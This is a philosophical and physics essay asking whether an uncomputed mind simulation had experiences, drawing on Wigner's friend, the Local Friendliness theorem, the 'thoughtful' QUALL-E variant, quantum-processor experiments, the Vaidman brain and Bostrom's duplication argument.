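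Evans (2024), in *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?*, discusses a similar case in classical physics. According to Poincaré's recurrence theorem, a closed system with a limited range of possible states will eventually return almost exactly to its starting state, though this may take an extremely long time. Somebody who lived in such a system would leave no record after it returned, but Evans notes that we would usually still regard everything that happened in between as real.

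### The midpoint argument

In Luke Somers's case of Alice and her sealed room, a quantum coin toss decides whether the computer undoes her. The case suggests a stronger objection to "never", which he stated in a few sentences. The version below applies it to Ruth and adds premises he left unstated.

The machine completes the forward pass at four o'clock, and the operator then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the operator leaves Ruth as she is. If it lands tails, the machine undoes the hour of computation.

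1. If the coin lands heads, Ruth's tooth hurt at half past three.
2. The physical events up to four o'clock are the same whether the coin lands heads or tails.
3. Whether Ruth's tooth hurts at half past three depends only on the physical events up to then.
4. So if the coin lands tails, her tooth also hurt at half past three.
5. Nothing that happens after four o'clock can make it false that her tooth hurt at half past three.
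6. So even after the machine has undone the hour, it is true that her tooth hurt.

The fourth step of the argument rules out "never", and the sixth rules out "cancelled". The answer could still be "once" or "twice", depending on whether the inverse pass also causes pain, which remains unsettled.

This argument applies directly only when nobody has yet decided whether to undo the run. If the operator planned to undo it from the start, the physical events before four o'clock include that plan, perhaps as a note on their desk. To extend the argument to this case, we need to assume that the note makes no difference to Ruth's toothache if the machine does the same thing either way.

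Aaronson can reject the first premise, because he leans towards saying that a system is never conscious if somebody could have restored its state. On this view, Ruth feels nothing even if the coin lands heads. This is consistent, but it means that undoing the run makes no difference, because Ruth would have felt nothing in a reversible run even if nobody ever undid it.

The second premise is hard to reject for a classical machine. The program, the starting file and the letter determine every digit of the forward pass, so a coin toss at four o'clock can't have changed any of those digits. Anyone who rejects the premise has to say that the toss affected the past.

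Somebody could reject the third premise because experiences take time. Perhaps what you feel now depends partly on what your brain does during the next half-second. But this would cast doubt only on the last half-second before four o'clock. For "never" to be the right answer, Ruth's pain at half past three must depend on an event half an hour later. Aaronson's arrow-of-time condition allows delays of billions of years.

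A participant in an online discussion of the talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, describes an odd case in which an embryo in a sealed box grows into an immortal cat if one atom decays. The box opens only if a second atom decays, which is extremely unlikely, or if the cat presses a switch. If the cat can be conscious only when traces of its life escape from the box, it could live for centuries while it remained unsettled whether it had felt anything, and it could give itself a conscious past by pressing the switch.

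Evans defends a conclusion much like the fourth step, using the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell's work on sedation. Some patients are awake during an operation but take a drug that stops them from remembering it. Carbonell argues that they should fear the pain as much as they would without the drug, because the drug doesn't change their psychological connection to the person on the operating table. Evans imagines somebody who enters a sealed laboratory, where she may be tortured before an outside observer reverses everything inside. He thinks she would be right to be afraid, because her connection to the person who suffers doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. This is a good reason to fear any pain that occurs in the laboratory, but the argument assumes that there will be pain.

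### Does the argument work for a quantum computer?

The midpoint argument depends on there being definite facts about what happens during the forward pass. There can be such facts on a quantum computer too. If Ruth's file and letter are definite at the start, and her program uses only ordinary reversible gates such as the Toffoli gate, the computer goes through the same simulated states as a classical machine would. It never combines alternative states, apart from whatever its error correction does to store the data.

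The difficulty arises if a quantum bit determines which of two letters Ruth reads. If the bit is in a combination of 0 and 1, by half past three the machine is in a combination of Ruth reading one letter and Ruth reading the other. Physicists disagree about what is happening to her then.

The physicist Eugene Wigner described a similar situation in 1961. His friend measures a quantum system in a sealed laboratory and sees one result, while Wigner, outside, describes the whole laboratory as a combination of results. In 2020, Bong and colleagues proved a theorem about two such friends. An observer outside each laboratory can either open it and ask what the friend saw, or reverse everything inside and then make a different measurement. Evans summarises the three assumptions of the theorem:

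- What somebody chooses to measure in one place doesn't affect events too far away for light to reach in time.
- The observers can choose their measurements freely.
- When anybody observes an event, it is a single real event, and not merely real relative to them.

Together, these assumptions limit how closely the results can be correlated. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations beyond this limit, so if it applies to the friends too, at least one assumption is false. Bong and colleagues measured such correlations in an experiment, but they used the paths of photons as the friends, and these hardly count as observers. *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* proposes a much harder experiment in which the friend is a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer.

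Evans thinks the theorem prevents us from treating the undone events like events in a classical system. If we keep the first two assumptions, we can't say that the laboratory had one definite history that no one outside saw. This weakens the second premise of the midpoint argument, since there may be no single set of physical events for it to refer to.

But Ruth could still have experiences during the forward pass even if there is no single history. On the many-worlds interpretation, both alternatives are real, so Ruth reads each letter in a different branch. Evans also discusses Eric Cavalcanti's view that what the friend sees may be real for her without being an event for the observer outside. On other theories, large combinations collapse into one alternative by themselves. If one of these theories is true, the machine couldn't keep Ruth in a combination for an hour, so it couldn't undo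 this kind of run.

It is also easier to defend the claim that Ruth had a toothache than the claim that she read a particular letter. Her tooth was already hurting, so it hurts in both alternatives, and the quantum bit affects only what she reads. Somebody can deny that there is any fact about which letter she read and still accept that she was in pain. To deny the pain too, they would have to say that nothing definite happens inside the machine until somebody opens it. In that case, what Ruth felt at half past three would again depend on what the operator does after four.

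### Does the inverse pass hurt?

During the inverse pass, Ruth's draft loses its last word, then the word before it, and her memories disappear in the same way. At half past four by the clock on the wall, the machine is back in the state it was in at half past three.

If Ruth feels anything at half past four, she feels what she felt at half past three, including the impression that time is moving forward. She can't notice that her draft is getting shorter, because she would have to remember that it had been longer, and the machine has already removed that memory.

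If experience depends only on the state a brain is in, it happened twice, because the inverse pass goes through all the same states. But if the operator paused the machine at half past three and left it switched on for a year, Ruth would stay in the same state all year, and few people would say that her tooth hurt for a year. Most functionalists would say that experience also depends on how one state leads to another.

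We can compare the two passes using two bits. The first is 1 if her brother's letter contains bad news, and the second is 1 if she remembers bad news. The memory bit starts at 0, and a reversible gate flips it if the letter bit is 1. In the forward pass, the gate turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), so she remembers the bad news. In the inverse pass, the same gate turns (1, 1) back into (1, 0).

Suppose somebody changes the letter bit to 0 just before the gate operates. In the forward pass, (0, 0) stays the same, so Ruth correctly remembers no bad news. In the inverse pass, (0, 1) stays the same, so the machine fails to clear her memory. She ends up at three o'clock remembering bad news from a letter that contains none and that she hasn't read yet.

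During the forward pass, Ruth's memory responds to the letter. During the inverse pass, her memory and the letter match only because the forward pass already made them match. By Chalmers's standard, which also covers inputs that never occurred, the inverse pass doesn't carry out Ruth's program, and this favours the view that her experience happened once. The inverse pass does carry out some program, but nobody has a theory of what it would be like to be a mind whose thoughts come before the reasons for them.

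The answer might change if time has no direction apart from the one that entropy gives it. In *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, Mlodinow and Brun (2013) argue that even a fully reversible memory has to be a memory of times when entropy was lower. They imagine a sealed vessel with two chambers, one of which starts with far more particles than the other. A turnstile between the chambers moves one position whenever a particle passes through, so its position records how many particles have crossed.

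Mlodinow and Brun argue that the turnstile is not a memory of the future, even though you could work out how many particles were still going to cross if you knew its final position. Their reason is that a real memory has to keep working when the thing it records is slightly different. If you nudge the particles at the start, the turnstile still counts them correctly. But if you nudge them at the end and calculate backwards, they almost certainly don't gather in the chamber they came from. They are spread more evenly at earlier times too, so the vessel no longer has the lopsided past that gave it a direction in time.

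Evans questions whether anyone inside a perfectly reversible laboratory could form records at all. The vessel also helps with this worry, because it is closed and reversible, yet its turnstile keeps a record of the past as long as nobody reverses the whole system.

Mlodinow and Brun conclude that if the universe's entropy began to fall, people would perceive time as running the other way. Everything would look normal to them, and they wouldn't see smoke going back down chimneys. This could apply to Ruth if the computer also simulates a room that absorbs her entropy. The room's entropy falls during the inverse pass, so from inside the simulation four o'clock would still seem to lie in the future. The inverse pass would then contain an ordinary hour of toothache, which outsiders would see in reverse, and the experience would have happened twice. Evans also mentions this possibility for the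 friend in the laboratory.

But this conclusion is about which way time would seem to run for somebody having experiences, and it doesn't show that anybody has them during the inverse pass. Johns (2018), in *Time's arrow and life's origin*, also argues that nobody has thoroughly established the link between entropy and our sense of time's direction. He thinks a convincing explanation would have to include the physical conditions that allowed life to begin. And Ruth's machine isn't a universe of its own. The operator applies the gates in a particular order, and each state in the inverse pass produces the one that came before it in the forward pass. If that order counts as the direction of causation, the inverse pass still runs Ruth's thinking backwards.

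Nathan Montgomery, a commenter under Aaronson's talk, thought there could be no consciousness without memory. If experience requires forming new memories, the inverse pass contains no experience, because it only removes memories. Carbonell's sedated patients show that pain doesn't require lasting memories, but they may still have remembered each moment for a few seconds. In the inverse pass, Ruth doesn't keep anything even that long.

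A computational functionalist has good reason to say the experience happened once, as long as the order of causes matters to experience. Someone who thinks the computational states alone are enough for experience, or that only entropy gives time a direction, should take seriously the view that it happened twice.

### If no record remains, did it happen?

Some members of Aaronson's audience asked him whether destroying every record of an atrocity such as the Holocaust, anywhere in the physical world, would mean that it had never happened. Many people were surprised that he was willing to accept that it would.

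He explained that it would take far more than burning books, emptying museums and silencing witnesses. The exact arrangement of the air and soil would still carry information about what had happened, and so would light travelling away from the Earth. Erasing all that information would mean reversing everything that had happened in the Earth's vicinity. Nobody has experienced anything like this, except on a tiny scale in some quantum interference experiments.

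A commenter, Resuna, objected that it was cowardly to say torture is real only if there is evidence of it. Aaronson replied by imagining that a supernova destroys the Earth. Distant aliens will never learn whether anyone lived there, but faint light from Earth keeps travelling through space, and in that sense "the universe knows". He concluded that the joys and sufferings of people on Earth were real. He makes an exception only when the laws of physics rule out any evidence of suffering, as when one branch of a quantum experiment merges back into another. He means that we then have no reason to think there was anything more than a simulation of suffering, not that real suffering stops counting.

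This answer, "never", is easier to accept for a simulation than for the atrocity. The atrocity's victims are living people, who would have been suffering before anyone reversed history. Aaronson accepts that his view would be wrong if anyone could reverse living people without damaging their brains. So if someone could really run the atrocity backwards, he should give up his view rather than conclude that nobody suffered.

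A computation that runs forwards and then backwards still happened, even though the universe afterwards looks "like it never happened at all," as someone put it in the online discussion of the talk. In the same way, if you tie a knot in a rope and untie it so carefully that the rope shows no sign of it, there was still once a knot in the rope.

Aristotle made a similar point about choice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Nobody chooses to have sacked Troy, he wrote, because people deliberate about the future, and the past can't be changed. He quoted the poet Agathon, who said that even a god can't undo what has been done. Uncomputing lets the operator change Ruth's present state, which is consistent with Agathon's claim.

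To defend "cancelled", someone would have to reject Agathon's claim. They might say that as of half past three, Ruth's tooth hurts at half past three, but as of five o'clock, it didn't hurt at half past three. This seems to need a second kind of time in which facts about the first kind can change. Evans suggests that erased events may be connected to theories of time travel that allow a traveller to change the past. Such theories may be coherent, but the mathematics of U and U⁻¹ doesn't require them.

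Aaronson's remarks about Schrödinger's cat may explain part of the appeal of calling an undone experience "cancelled". To prove that a cat was in a combination of alive and dead, you would need such precise control over it that you could also bring the dead cat back to life. He asks in what sense the cat was ever dead. The question is fair because we normally think of death as permanent. The same doubt doesn't apply to pain, because a temporary pain such as a headache still happened after it goes away.

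The philosopher Michael Dummett explored a different way of connecting the past to records in *The Reality of the Past* (1969). We learn to talk about the past by learning what counts as evidence for it, such as memories and traces. An anti-realist concludes that a statement about the past can't be true if nothing could ever count as evidence for that statement. On this view, if every trace of Ruth's toothache has gone, it isn't true that her tooth hurt.

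Dummett saw that this conflicts with how we connect statements made at different times. If "Ruth's tooth hurts" is true at half past three, then "Ruth's tooth hurt at half past three" should be true at five o'clock. The anti-realist has to give up this connection or explain it differently. In *Truth and the Past* (2004), Dummett moved to a less extreme view, on which a statement about the past can be true if somebody in the right place at the time could have confirmed it. If Ruth had a toothache, she was the person best placed to confirm it.

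Even a strict anti-realist might not be able to dismiss her undone hour. The machine keeps no trace of the run, but the operator remembers starting it. If the letter was definite and nothing random happened during the run, the operator can also recalculate her whole hour. The operator can therefore have excellent evidence about which computation took place, and that evidence would remain unless somebody undid the operator too.

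## Could an undone mind leave evidence that it had an experience?

The physicist John Preskill once told Aaronson a story about a quantum computer that can pass for a human in conversation. To check that it is a quantum computer, its builders have it factor a 10,000-digit number. Then they ask what this felt like, and whether it branched into many parallel copies that later came back together or stayed a single consciousness. The computer answers that it might have known before, but now it can't remember. Aaronson likes to tell this story when people ask whether the interpretation of quantum mechanics has any observable consequences.

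The computer couldn't have kept a memory of what one alternative was like, because that memory would be leftover data, which the computer has to uncompute before its alternatives can interfere. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024) mention in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* that if somebody undoes an observer's measurement, the observer can't know what the result was, or even that anyone undid the measurement. Otherwise people could use undone observers to send messages faster than light.

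After her hour is undone, Ruth can't tell anyone whether her tooth hurt during it, but she might be able to leave a note that survives the inverse pass.

### Wigner's friend

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a system changes. An isolated system changes smoothly and reversibly, so a combination of alternatives stays a combination. When somebody measures the system, it collapses into one alternative. These rules conflict in Wigner's story about his friend in the sealed laboratory. The friend applies the collapse rule after seeing a result, while Wigner treats the whole laboratory as an isolated system still in a combination.

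Wigner found this absurd, because it implied that his friend had been "in a state of suspended animation" until Wigner asked about the result. He concluded that conscious beings play a different role from measuring devices in quantum mechanics, and that the usual equations don't hold for conscious beings.

Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) point out in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* that, with complete control over the laboratory, Wigner could in principle make a measurement that always gives the same answer if the laboratory is still in a combination of states. If the friend's observation had caused a collapse, the measurement would give either of two answers with equal odds.

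### Deutsch's note

The physicist David Deutsch added testimony to this test in 1985, as Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel recount in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*. He imagined a human-level artificial intelligence on a quantum computer, which observes a quantum system and leaves a message saying that it saw a definite result. Suppose Ruth is the observer, and a quantum bit determines whether her brother's letter contains good news or bad news:

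1. The operator puts the bit into an equal combination of 0 (good news) and 1 (bad news).
2. Ruth reads the letter. The machine is now in a combination of Ruth having read good news and Ruth having read bad news.
3. She writes a note saying that she has read one letter and knows what it said, without adding what it said.
4. The machine uncomputes everything except the note.
5. The operator applies a Hadamard gate to the bit and reads it.

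In symbols, leaving out the factors of 1/√2, steps 2 to 4 are:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩) |ready⟩ |blank⟩ → |0⟩ |good⟩ |note⟩ + |1⟩ |bad⟩ |note⟩ → (|0⟩ + |1⟩) |ready⟩ |note⟩

Each bracket describes one part of the machine: the bit, Ruth's mind and the paper. At the end, the bit is back in its original combination, which the Hadamard gate always turns into 0. If Ruth's reading had caused a collapse, the bit would be definitely 0 or definitely 1 before the gate, and the operator would read 0 only half the time. The chance of twenty 0s in a row would then be about one in a million.

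The test works only if the note is the same in both alternatives. If Ruth's handwriting were shakier after bad news, the note would record which letter she had read, and the interference would disappear. But she can write down anything that doesn't depend on the letter, including that her tooth hurts.

Suppose the bit comes out as 0 every time. On the many-worlds interpretation, there were two Ruths for a while, one who read good news and one who read bad news. Each truthfully wrote that she had read one letter. The machine then removed the difference between them and left the note that both had written.

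On a relational interpretation, facts hold only relative to an observer. What the letter said was a fact for Ruth while she remembered it, but it was never a fact for the operator. The operator can accept that the note is true and still deny that there is any fact, from outside, about which letter she read.

On a theory in which Ruth's reading causes a collapse, she read one particular letter, and the note is true in the ordinary sense. But the bit would then come out as 1 in about half of the runs, because uncomputing can't bring back an alternative that no longer exists. A long series of 0s would therefore rule out this kind of theory, but it wouldn't distinguish between the many-worlds and relational interpretations, which predict the same results.

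### Why the note is only a report

The operator could predict the note without knowing anything about Ruth's experience by running her program twice on an ordinary computer, once with good news and once with bad news. If she writes the same note both times, she must also write it when the bit is in a combination of both values, because in quantum mechanics each alternative develops as it would on its own. A one-line program that prints the same sentence would pass the test too. Wiseman and colleagues don't consider such a message useful for their own experiment.

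The note is as good evidence as any other report from Ruth. If you would believe her when she runs on an ordinary computer and complains about her tooth, you have the same reason to believe the note, because the same processing produced it. If you think an emulation would complain without feeling anything, you can say the same about the note.

Aaronson explores the arrow-of-time condition without claiming to know that it is correct. It implies that if you can control a system well enough to observe interference between its alternative states, you shouldn't regard it as conscious, because it isn't doing anything irreversible. If the condition is correct, the interference that makes Deutsch's test succeed is a reason to think that no conscious being wrote the note.

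We would learn more about experience if the test failed. If the interference disappeared for Ruth but not for an equally large program that nobody considers conscious, that would support Wigner's idea that consciousness makes a physical difference. The experimenters would first have to rule out ordinary errors in the machine, which also destroy interference.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

Bong and colleagues turned Wigner's thought experiment into a theorem about results that anyone could check afterwards. Its three assumptions, which they collectively call Local Friendliness, are free choice, no faster-than-light influence, and observed events that are real for everyone.

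A simple version of the experiment needs one friend. Charlie, in a sealed laboratory, and Bob, far away, each receive one of two entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated. Every measurement has two possible results. Charlie always makes the same measurement. Alice, who controls his laboratory, then chooses at random between asking him for his result, which she adopts as her own, and undoing his measurement so that she can measure the particle in a different way. Bob chooses at random between two measurements. With suitable settings, quantum mechanics predicts that Alice's and Bob's results will follow this pattern about 85% of the time:

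| | Bob makes measurement 1 | Bob makes measurement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks Charlie | Results differ | Results match |
| Alice undoes Charlie | Results differ | Results differ |

Local Friendliness limits the average to 75%. To see why there has to be a limit, suppose the pattern held every time:

1. When Alice asks Charlie, Bob's result differs from Charlie's if Bob makes measurement 1, and matches it if he makes measurement 2.
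2. Alice's choice can't affect what Charlie has already seen or what Bob sees far away. So Bob's results must be related to Charlie's in the same way when she undoes Charlie.
3. In those runs, Alice's own result always differs from Bob's. It must therefore match Charlie's undone result if Bob makes measurement 1, and differ from it if he makes measurement 2.
4. Alice's result would then depend on Bob's choice, which is too far away to affect it.

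The argument depends on Charlie having seen one definite result even in the runs where Alice undoes him and nobody can ever ask what it was. If he has no such result in those runs, the third step refers to something that doesn't exist, and the contradiction disappears. Everyone can agree on his result when Alice asks him for it, so it is the undone runs that challenge the idea of absolute facts. If the quantum prediction holds for somebody like Charlie, we have to give up his definite result in those runs, free choice or the ban on faster-than-light influence.

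Bell's 1964 theorem gives the same 75% limit for this arrangement, but it needs a stronger assumption, for instance that the results of all possible measurements are fixed in advance. Bong and colleagues assume only that measurements somebody actually made have results. They also showed that quantum mechanics exceeds their limits in a version with three choices on each side, where those limits are looser than Bell's.

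In their experiment, the measured system was a photon's polarisation, and the "observer" was the photon's path. An optical device sent the photon along different paths depending on its polarisation, so the path carried information about the polarisation. The experimenters could reverse this process. The results violated the Local Friendliness limits, one of them even with roughly 20% noise.

### A friend who can think

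The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an observer, so a sceptic can deny that any friend the experimenters manage to undo was an observer. Wiseman and colleagues therefore replace the assumption about observed events with assumptions about thoughts. The friend they imagine is QUALL-E, a human-level AI running on a quantum computer.

People first talk to QUALL-E normally until they are convinced that it can think as well as they can. It then observes its particle, thinks about the result and sends Alice a message. Alice either reads the message or returns it unopened while the computer undoes about a second of QUALL-E's thinking. The theorem covers only thoughts that QUALL-E has communicated, but Wiseman and colleagues count a returned message as communication. They compare it to an email, which communicates the sender's thoughts even if nobody opens it.

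They show that six assumptions can't all be true, and they match each one with an approach to quantum mechanics that rejects it:

| Assumption | What it means | Approach that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A random choice isn't correlated with relevant events that it could affect only by acting faster than light or backwards in time | Hidden-variable theories, such as Bohmian mechanics |
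| Physical Supervenience | Every thought depends on physical events in a limited region, such as a brain or processor | A version of many-worlds that adds a mind outside the physical world |
| Ego Absolutism | Thoughts that I can communicate are real without qualification, and not just real for me or in my branch | Ordinary many-worlds, relational quantum mechanics and QBism, which treats quantum states as personal beliefs |
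| Friendliness | If a system shows independent cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine | Theories in which large combinations collapse spontaneously |
| Human-level AI | A digital computer could run one | Roger Penrose's theory that minds do something no computer can |
| Universal quantum computing | Very large and very fast quantum computers are physically possible | Theories in which thinking causes collapse |

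*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) explains how the assumptions about thoughts replace the assumption about observed events. Friendliness implies that QUALL-E's thought about its result is as real as mine, and Ego Absolutism implies that mine is absolutely real. Physical Supervenience implies that the thought belongs to a particular place and time, so we can treat it as an event. QUALL-E's result then has one definite value even if Alice undoes the thought, and the argument about Charlie applies.

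Someone who thinks that Ruth never feels anything in an undone run would probably reject Friendliness, at least for minds that an operator can undo. Anyone who thinks that all her thoughts were real, and who accepts the other assumptions, has to say that some of them, such as her thoughts about a letter selected by a quantum bit, were real only for her or only in one branch. The theorem gives no direct reason to doubt a toothache that is the same in every alternative, because the inequality doesn't involve it.

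Wiseman and colleagues write about thoughts rather than sensations or consciousness to avoid disputes about what consciousness is. Their experiment could therefore succeed without showing that QUALL-E had felt anything. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that the assumptions are well supported if the thoughts need not be conscious, and suggests that justifying the assumptions requires the thoughts to be conscious. For example, Wiseman and colleagues appeal to Descartes's certainty about his own thoughts, and this appeal is most convincing if the thoughts are conscious.

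Kent also argues that the theorem needs a stronger assumption, because the number of thinkers might change during the experiment. If the computer contained one thinker at the start, two while it was in a combination, and one again afterward, QUALL-E's result would not belong to any single thought. He argues that such changes could arise naturally even in versions of quantum theory with only one world.

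The experiment also relies on trust, because Alice can't verify that QUALL-E looked at the particle in the runs she undoes. Wiseman and colleagues therefore treat QUALL-E as a participant who must agree to take part. They suggest repeating the experiment with several willing AIs, much as scientists repeat an experiment in another laboratory when they worry that the first one's reports may be unreliable.

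They wanted an experiment that might be possible within decades, if current trends continue. But Zeng and colleagues quote their estimate that it would take about 10¹⁹ logical qubits (quantum bits protected by error correction) and about 10¹⁴ successive steps. To finish in a second, the computer would have to complete each step in a hundredth of a trillionth of a second. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review, describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

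### Tests on quantum processors

Researchers have started with much simpler friends. Zeng and colleagues use a group of qubits as the friend and a CNOT gate as the friend's measurement. The gate flips one of the friend's qubits if the measured qubit is 1, and applying it again undoes the measurement. The outside observer can either "peek" at the friend's qubits or reverse the gates and measure the original qubit directly.

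They use a statistic called the branch factor to rate how much a friend resembles an observer. It was 0 for the single-photon friends in earlier experiments, and they observed violations of the inequality they tested at values up to 16. They acknowledge that there is no clear consensus on which property makes something an observer, and list alternatives such as mass, irreversibility, agency and consciousness. They also proved that one friend is enough for their inequality, which makes the circuits smaller.

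Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, instead built friends that act on what they observe. The most elaborate is a betting agent:

1. A memory qubit stores the result of a first measurement.
2. The agent bets that a second measurement will give 1. Its stake is 1/4 if the first result was 0, and 3/4 if it was 1.
3. The circuit rotates the measured qubit, so that the second result has a 75% chance of matching the first.
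4. Another memory qubit stores the second result, and the circuit updates a two-qubit "wallet" with any winnings.

If Alice chooses to undo the agent, the circuit reverses all of this, including the bet. The complete experiment uses eight qubits: the entangled pair, the two memory qubits, the wallet and two qubits that generate Alice's and Bob's random choices.

Laux and Cavalcanti ran each of four agents 100,000 times on the IBM processor ibm_marrakesh. They report a value S, which must be 0 or less under Local Friendliness and can reach about 0.828 in quantum mechanics. S equals 8w − 6, where w is the average rate at which the results follow the pattern above. The last column lists w.

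| Agent | What it does | Two-qubit gates when Alice undoes it | S | Average rate (limit 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Sets another qubit to match the result | 5 | 0.465 | 80.8% |
| Guessing | Predicts the second result from the first | 7 | 0.435 | 80.4% |
| Always-3/4 | Stakes the same amount every time | 7 | 0.378 | 79.7% |
| Betting | Chooses its stake from the first result | 9 | 0.306 | 78.8% |

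All four broke the limit by more than three standard errors. In the runs that Alice didn't undo, the betting agent staked the right amount 91.8% of the time after a 0 and 98.7% of the time after a 1.

Nothing in these experiments is a candidate for having experiences. The betting agent has two bits of memory and follows a rule the experimenters worked out in advance. Laux and Cavalcanti say none of their agents should count as satisfying the assumptions of the "thoughtful" theorem.

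The experiments don't rule out faster-than-light influence either, because Alice's and Bob's qubits are on the same chip. To rule it out for the longest circuit, the two sides would have to be about 1.8 kilometres apart. The same processor also generates the random choices, so the experimenters can't be sure they're independent of everything else.

The violation shrinks as the agents become more complex, as Wigner might have hoped. Ordinary noise can explain this, since more complex agents need more gates, but the data don't rule out that complexity also has an effect of its own. Experimenters could separate the two by comparing an agent with a circuit that has the same number of gates and the same noise but doesn't behave like an agent.

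How far a quantum system can be an agent is also disputed. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that two of its minimal conditions for agency conflict with the no-cloning theorem. A quantum computer could still simulate an agent, but only with a lot of help from classical controls that fix which alternatives it must distinguish. Laux and Cavalcanti's agents have this help, because the experimenters chose both the alternatives, 0 and 1, and the response to each.

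### The Vaidman brain

An operator could also learn Ruth's answer to a question while hardly running her. Aaronson calls this the Vaidman brain, after a thought experiment about a package that may contain a bomb. Looking inside sets the bomb off, but someone with a quantum computer can find out whether it is there with only a tiny risk of an explosion.

Suppose the operator asks Ruth whether her tooth hurts. A control qubit determines whether the machine runs her, and it starts at "off". One way to carry out the procedure is to repeat these steps:

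1. Rotate the control slightly, which gives "on" an amplitude of ε if the control was at "off".
2. If the control is on, run Ruth until she answers.
3. If she answers yes, make a permanent record. If she answers no, record nothing.
4. Uncompute the run.

Let ε be 0.01, so the probability of "on" after one rotation is 0.01² = 0.0001. If Ruth's answer is no, nothing distinguishes the alternatives from outside, so the small rotations add up. After 100 rounds the control has rotated by about 1 radian, and the probability of finding it on is sin²(1), or 71%.

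If her answer is yes, the record acts like the exploding bomb and prevents interference. In each round there is a 99.99% chance that no record appears and the control returns to "off", so the next rotation starts again from there. The probabilities add up instead of the amplitudes, so the total chance of a record appearing over 100 rounds is only about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

| Rounds | Probability that the control is on, if she would say no | Total probability that the machine ever ran her, if she would say yes |
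|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 71% | 1.0% |
| 157 | Almost 100% | 1.6% |

After 157 rounds, the operator looks at the control and the records. If the control is on and there is no record, Ruth's answer is no. If the control is off, her answer is almost certainly yes, even though there is probably no record of her giving it. The procedure avoids running her only if she would say yes. If she would say no, the probabilities of running her in each round add up to about 79, the same total as for 79 ordinary runs.

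A "yes" obtained this way is good evidence of what Ruth would say if the machine ran her, but poor evidence that she had a toothache during the procedure. If only one alternative ever becomes real, the chance that the machine never ran her is more than 98%, so probably nobody felt any pain.

Aaronson asks whether a person in this situation is conscious only in the small part of the quantum state where the simulation runs, or whether the whole system is conscious. His arrow-of-time condition implies that the simulation isn't conscious at all, because the machine has to protect it from decoherence. On the many-worlds interpretation, the machine did run Ruth, and she said that her tooth hurt in 157 branches, each with a weight of about 0.0001.

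## How much experience would such runs contain?

Whether the Vaidman brain's 157 low-weight branches amount to one small pain or many depends on whether running the same hour again adds a second hour of pain. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks this about two atom-for-atom identical brains. He distinguishes Duplication, the view that the brains produce two experiences that feel exactly alike, from Unification, the view that they produce only one.

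Bostrom defends Duplication by showing what Unification implies. If somebody copies a brain in severe pain, Unification implies that the copy adds no pain to the world, so the pain is no reason to avoid making the copy. If the universe is infinite, as it may be, chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody could ever cause pain, because every possible pain would exist anyway.

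Unification also makes it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 kelvin, but they are rare, so we can trust our own reading. Under unification, each distinct experience occurs only once, so mistaken readings are as common as correct ones.

Bostrom found only one explicit opinion on the matter in the literature, Arnold Zuboff's, which favours Unification. Bostrom's reasons for rejecting Unification also apply to a single machine that runs Ruth's hour twice. He thinks it would be odd if your experience depended on whether a matching brain existed millions of years ago, and it would be just as odd if Ruth's toothache depended on whether somebody had already run her file.

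He then asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines splitting a computer lengthwise through every wire and component, so that each half runs the whole program. Inserting insulation between the halves creates the second experience, because each half could then respond separately to different inputs. Drawing an imaginary line between them beforehand, or moving them apart afterwards, adds no experience.

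This suggests an answer to Aaronson's question about a computer that simulates your brain three times and takes a majority vote. If the computer completes three separate runs and compares only the results, there are three experiences. If it triples every gate and votes after each one, there is only one experience. No copy runs more than a single gate on its own, and Bostrom thinks a single gate is far too simple to produce an experience.

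### One life on a reversible machine

Suppose a reversible machine runs all eighty years of Ruth's life. If it saved a million billion bits a second, its history would grow to about 316 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Bennett's checkpoint scheme from 1989 needs much less memory, but the machine has to repeat parts of the run.

The scheme divides the life into segments. In the version used here, a checkpoint consists of Ruth's state at the end of a segment and the history of that segment. To get through two segments, the machine does the following:

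1. It runs the first segment and keeps the checkpoint.
2. It runs the second segment, starting from that checkpoint.
3. It undoes the first segment, which clears the first checkpoint and frees its memory.

This takes three segment runs, two forward and one inverse. The machine can then treat the pair as one longer segment and apply the same three steps to two pairs, then to two groups of four, and so on. Each time the length doubles, the number of runs triples. For 2ⁿ segments the machine needs

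3ⁿ segment runs, of which (3ⁿ + 1)/2 are forward and (3ⁿ − 1)/2 are inverse.

Forward runs always outnumber inverse runs by exactly one. Undoing the first half cancels its surplus of one forward run, leaving only the surplus from the second half.

With n = 10, there are 1,024 segments of about four weeks each. The machine performs 59,049 segment runs, 29,525 forward and 29,524 inverse. It stores at most 11 segment histories at once, which together take up about 3.4 zettabytes. No other scheme of this type runs as many steps with so little extra memory.

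The table gives this report's calculation of how many years of experience Ruth's life would contain under four counting rules. The machine can run the life as one segment and keep its whole history, or divide it into 32 or 1,024 segments.

| What we count | 1 segment (316 zettabytes) | 32 segments (59 zettabytes) | 1,024 segments (3.4 zettabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct experiences | 80 years | 80 years | 80 years |
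| Forward passes | 80 years | 305 years | 2,307 years |
| All passes | 80 years | 608 years | 4,613 years |
| Forward minus inverse passes | 80 years | 2.5 years | 4 weeks |

An engineer who wanted to save memory could therefore multiply the total by 29 if we count only forward passes, or by 58 if we count all passes. Ruth would remember the same eighty years in each case.

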